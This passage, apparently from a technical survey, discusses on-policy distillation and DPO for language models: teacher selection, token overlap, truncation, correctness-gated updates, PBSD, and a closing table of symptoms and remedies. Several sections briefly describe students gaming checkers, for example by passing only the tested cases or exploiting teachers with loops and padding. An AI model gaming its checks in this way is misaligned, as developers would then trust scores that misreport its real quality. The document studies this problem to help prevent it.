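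Thinking patterns may not be the whole explanation. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the standard Qwen3 4B and the 1.7B base model, the pair that collapsed in Cui and colleagues' experiments, end their answers with different tokens. A teacher trained directly from a base model may share the student's end token, so part of its advantage could be that it did not penalise the student for stopping.

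Experiments with teachers from the student's own family showed that the teacher needs to offer new abilities. R1-Distill 1.5B gained little from R1-Distill 7B, but much more from Skywork-OR1-Math 7B, which is the same 7B model after reinforcement learning. Qwen3 1.7B learned more from a 4B teacher trained with reinforcement learning than from one without it. R1-Distill 1.5B closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL 1.5B, even though JustRL scored slightly lower than R1-Distill 7B.

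### Distilling in reverse

JustRL 1.5B is R1-Distill 1.5B after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used it as the student in two separate distillation runs, one with R1-Distill 1.5B as the teacher and the other with R1-Distill 7B. Both times, the student fell back to about the level it had before reinforcement learning, and the two training curves were nearly identical.

The formula predicts the fall with the 1.5B teacher, because the optimum of ordinary distillation is the teacher itself. The fall with the 7B teacher is more surprising. A developer could have picked that teacher for its higher score and lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. Li and colleagues conclude that the two R1-Distill models had learned the same patterns from the same data and differed mainly in how well they fitted it. Wu and colleagues likewise found that a difference in size alone transfers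 very little.

The condition is hard to apply in advance because Li and colleagues infer a teacher's new abilities from its training history instead of measuring them. Comparing the teachers' scores with correctness would not have exposed the unhelpful one, R1-Distill 7B. With R1-Distill 1.5B as the student, a random correct answer had a higher average advantage than a random incorrect one 73% of the time under JustRL and 75% of the time under R1-Distill 7B. Li and colleagues suggest that the 7B teacher's signals for different tokens partly cancel when training adds them up, but they did not test this. A short trial run is therefore safer than a score computed before training.

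### Agreement on likely tokens

In the successful run with JustRL as the teacher, the overlap ratio rose from about 72% to 91%. It stagnated in the run with R1-Distill 7B. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of each model's probability. Li and colleagues found that training on the shared tokens alone worked about as well as training on the student's whole top 16. Training only on tokens in just one of the two lists worked much worse.

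This result follows partly from the use of reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's probability, so tokens outside the shared set contribute little to the loss. The result does not contradict the gains from TIDE, whose top-token loss weights tokens by the teacher's probability.

According to the code page for *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the training library verl now reports the overlap ratio during distillation. A high ratio doesn't prove that training is going well, because the student's and teacher's predictions can also match when the student is stuck repeating the same text.

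### Starting the student closer to the teacher

If the overlap is low, the developer can first fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Li and colleagues tried this with the pair that had worked badly, the 1.7B base model and the standard Qwen3 4B. They had the teacher answer 200,000 mathematics problems, discarded unfinished or repetitive answers, and fine-tuned the student on the rest for one pass. They then ran on-policy distillation on about 30,000 other problems. The student started with a much higher overlap, trained more smoothly and stayed ahead of a student that had skipped the fine-tuning.

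The student that skipped SFT also had far less training in total, so the comparison does not show that SFT is the best use of the extra compute. But the result fits Cui and colleagues' finding that a student with a supervised warm-up never collapsed. Filtering the SFT data matters because training on looping answers would teach the student to loop, which the warm-up is meant to prevent.

The choice of prompts can also bring the models closer. JustRL had been trained on problems followed by a short instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. When Li and colleagues used that wording during distillation, the student recovered about 85% of the teacher's performance, compared with about 80% when they used a different instruction with the same problems. This change is easy to try because it doesn't require new problems.

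Using problems from the teacher's training data also raised accuracy, compared with similar problems the teacher had not trained on. However, the student's choices became much less varied, so Li and colleagues recommend mixing in other problems. The more accurate run had a lower overlap ratio, which is another reason not to judge a run by that ratio alone.

### Limiting how far the teacher must follow

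A teacher may score the start of a student's answer reliably and the end unreliably. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them at several points and let the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the difference was 2 points. The student was probably already struggling in answers this long, so the decline may be milder on typical answers.

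*O²PD* (2026) found a similar decline with a 4B teacher and a 1.7B student on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the teacher's continuations got worse along incorrect student answers but not along correct ones. Its method therefore trains on the whole answer when the answer is correct and only on the opening when the answer is incorrect.

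A simpler option is to shorten all training answers. Li and colleagues distilled JustRL into R1-Distill 1.5B, testing six limits on answer length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while 10,000 and 15,000 led to late collapses that began at the ends of answers and spread towards the beginning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, trained only on the openings of answers and matched full distillation with 2 to 47 times less compute.

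The developer can also change the teacher. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct solutions from openings the student wrote, then distils as usual. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for all three teacher–student pairs tested. The method makes the student's text less unfamiliar to the teacher, but requires a round of reinforcement learning on the larger model.

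### Noisy scores and the choice of teacher

Larger teachers are not necessarily better at scoring a student's text. Ding and Zhang found that a 235B teacher gave final answers advantages of the wrong sign about half the time, a 30B teacher did so 34.7% of the time, and a 4B teacher did so less often still.

The largest teacher gave negative advantages to 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the incorrect ones, so the sign of the advantage carried almost no information about correctness. The advantage is negative whenever the teacher gives an answer a lower probability than the student does, even if both models favour that answer. For example, a correct answer gets a negative advantage if the student gives it a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.90.

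Students improved even without a teacher when trained with a fixed penalty on unlikely tokens. Ding and Zhang then varied that penalty between 0.5 and 1, making it larger where the student was more uncertain. On three mathematics competitions, this raised Qwen3 1.7B's average accuracy from 9.6% to 35.8%, compared with 22.2% for distillation from the 4B teacher.

Much of that gain may come from an ability the model already had. Those scores were all measured with thinking mode off, and the untrained model reaches 35.2% with it on. After the teacher-free training, the model scored 40.7% with thinking mode on, so the training did add something. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters.

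A student's improvement does not show that its teacher's scores were sound. A smaller teacher that shares the student's tendencies can be a better first choice than the largest one available, and any teacher is worth the extra compute only if training with it gives better results than training without one.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a theoretical study of noisy teachers, stresses that both the text on which the teacher gives feedback and the direction of KL matter.

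### Letting a checker decide the direction

When a program can check final answers, correctness can limit what the teacher's scores may do. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, replace the teacher advantage A of each token with

max(0, A) if the answer is correct, and min(0, A) if it is incorrect

The checker decides whether an update may raise or lower a token's probability, and the teacher decides how strongly.

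| | Teacher rates the token higher than the student does | Teacher rates it lower |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Raise its probability | No update |
| Incorrect answer | No update | Lower its probability |

Suppose a student chooses between a right and a wrong token, and gives the right one a probability of 0.6 while the teacher gives it 0.4. Ordinary distillation lowers the student's probability to 0.4. The gated version makes no update, so it stays at 0.6. If the student starts at 0.3 and the teacher is at 0.7, the gated version raises the student's probability until it reaches 0.7, then stops.

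The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Both teachers are 4B models trained with GRPO. The reversed gate keeps exactly the updates that the normal gate removes.

| | Qwen3 4B student (%) | Qwen3 1.7B base student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 42.0 | 17.3 |
| Teacher | 50.4 | 30.9 |
| Ordinary distillation | 47.8 | 20.9 |
| Extrapolation, λ = 1.25 | 47.9 | 21.6 |
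| Gated distillation | 49.1 | 22.8 |
| Reversed gate | 44.6 | Not tested |

The gate removed 40% to 50% of the token updates, yet accuracy rose. The reversed gate did worse than ordinary distillation on every benchmark, which is good evidence that the direction of the removed updates matters. However, the average gain over ordinary distillation was less than two points, and the gated 4B student scored slightly lower on MATH500.

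Lin, Zhao and colleagues also prove that a small gated update cannot lower accuracy or move the student away from the teacher. The proof applies to an idealised update and assumes that the teacher has the form

πT = πθ · exp(b · Q) / Z

where Q is the student's chance of finishing correctly after choosing a given token, and b is a positive number that may differ from one position to another. Such a teacher already favours every token in line with its chance of success. It would have no taste for loops or padding, so the theorem gives no protection against the teachers that students exploit.

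The gate may do little to stop loops. In the earlier example, the advantage was +0.04 for continuing a loop and −1.61 for leaving it. If the answer is wrong either way, the gate removes the small reward for continuing but keeps the large penalty for leaving, which accounts for more than 97% of the push towards longer loops. The gate helps only if leaving often leads to a correct answer, because the penalty then disappears. In the 4B run, answers grew from about 1,600 tokens to over 6,700 despite the gate. The longer answers may be useful reasoning, but the accuracy scores cannot rule out padding.

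### Using the teacher as a reference

A reward can also change the target itself. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, start from the RLHF objective and put the teacher in the place of the reference model:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(πθ ‖ πT)

By the same derivation as in DPO, the optimum is

π⋆(y | x) = πT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Suppose the teacher answers correctly half the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With β = 0.5, the optimal student answers correctly 88% of the time. But it still copies the teacher's relative preferences among correct answers, including any preference for padded ones.

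PBSD itself does not measure r. Its teacher is the initial version of the student with a worked solution added to the prompt. For each problem, the teacher writes one answer and the student writes another without seeing the solution. PBSD then applies the DPO loss with the teacher as the reference, always treating the teacher's answer as preferred.

The table compares PBSD with GRPO and with OPSD, which trains the student to match the same kind of teacher directly. The mathematics scores are averages over three competitions. In the tool-use test, the model must write the correct call to a software tool.

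| Model | Mathematics (%): before / GRPO / OPSD / PBSD | Tool use (%): before / GRPO / OPSD / PBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3 / 37.5 / 43.2 / 44.3 | 36.9 / 42.9 / 37.2 / 44.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.9 / 62.6 / 63.5 / 64.0 | 45.7 / 58.9 / 53.9 / 60.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.5 / 63.8 / 64.2 / 65.2 | 61.3 / 68.8 / 65.6 / 72.0 |

PBSD led in every row, but its lead over OPSD in mathematics was at most 1.1 points, and the tool-use test has only 94 examples. PBSD was also more stable. On AIME 2025, its scores stayed roughly level up to 1,000 steps, while OPSD's peaked early and then declined. Refreshing the teacher every five steps lowered the 4B model's average from 64.0% to 63.4%, so updating the reference did not bring the benefit reported for TR-DPO.

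These results do not show that PBSD reaches the reward-tilted optimum. For student answers sampled from a fixed copy πold, the loss is smallest at

π ∝ πT · ( πT / πold )^(1/β)

The comparisons therefore imply a reward of log(πT / πold), which measures how much an answer resembles the teacher's, not how good it is. This is generalised distillation with λ = 1 + 1/β, or 11 at the default β of 0.1. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the student gives each 50%, this target gives the first answer a probability of 98.9%.

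PBSD avoids this extreme by sampling new student answers for every update. As the student approaches the teacher, the comparisons become less informative, and the expected update is zero once the two match. In the ideal case, training therefore ends with the student matching the plain teacher. If every pair had the same weight, the push against the student's own answers would also average out to zero, and training would amount to SFT on fresh teacher answers. Yu, Liao and colleagues tested SFT only on the dataset's solutions, so it is unclear how much the preference loss adds.

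The student could still exploit this method in two ways. First, the method labels the teacher's answer as preferred even when the student's is equally good, so the student can learn the teacher's style along with its knowledge. Second, training cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, whereas the teacher's full answers to a set of hard problems averaged between 5,800 and 28,500 tokens. The comparisons therefore often cover only the beginnings of answers, where a teacher that has seen the solution may sound more certain than the student has reason to be.

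### What an outside reward costs

A student can also game a checker. In programming, it can pass the tests with code that handles only the tested cases. A checker that compares final answers accepts a correct number reached by invalid reasoning, and the gate then reinforces every token in that answer that the teacher rates higher than the student does. Such a checker can also reject a valid solution, and training can then only lower the probability of that solution's tokens. Cui and colleagues found both kinds of error when they checked disputed solutions by hand.

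A final-answer checker can only score finished answers, so it is hard to combine with training on short openings. Once the checker's score is used as the reward, it is no longer independent evidence of quality, so the developer needs to evaluate the student on different problems and read some of its answers manually.

No program can reliably check summaries, advice or most conversation. Developers usually use a reward model trained on human preferences instead, which brings back the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in RLHF. For these tasks, a developer has more to gain from a well-matched teacher, a supervised start and early stopping, with a small set of human judgements kept out of training.

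### Symptoms and first remedies

The table covers remedies for both DPO and distillation. None has strong evidence, which would require repeated controlled tests on large models. "Moderate" means a clear effect across several models, tasks or settings, and "limited" means small gains or results from only one or two student–teacher pairs.

| Symptom | First remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DPO reduces refusals although the data favour them | Remove pairs with high CHES scores | Moderate: large effect in two models of up to 8B |
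| DPO's win rate peaks and then falls | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then try a larger β | Moderate: same pattern for several losses and sizes up to 6.9B |
| The implicit reward ranks pairs well but the policy does not | Lower β, watching for degenerate text | Moderate: two 7B models |
| With stored answers, progress towards the teacher bends away from a power law | Use more varied or fresh answers | Moderate: three tasks, but students of at most 250 million parameters |
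| Student and teacher favour different end tokens | Score all end tokens as one choice | Moderate for length in three model families; no consistent gain in accuracy |
| Overlap is low at the start, or loops appear early | Fine-tune on filtered teacher answers first | Limited: Li and colleagues and Cui and colleagues tested the same pair |
| The student stagnates or declines under a higher-scoring teacher | Choose a teacher with post-training the student lacks | Moderate: two model families, mathematics only |
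| Training becomes unstable late in long answers | Shorten the training answers | Moderate: Li and colleagues tested six lengths, and Zhang and colleagues matched full training with openings |
| The teacher's top-rated answers are long or repetitive | Mask answers that reach the length limit | Limited: one student, gains of 0.5 to 3.1 points |
| Extreme scores dominate, or padding raises the average | Clip or compress the scores | Limited: Wang and colleagues found gains of 0.1 to 2.3 points for one student |
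| The teacher favours tokens in answers that a checker rejects | Gate the updates by correctness | Limited: two pairs, gains of 1.3 and 1.9 points |
| Self-distillation peaks early and then declines | Try PBSD with a fixed teacher | Limited: one model family, gains of 0.5 to 1.1 points in mathematics |
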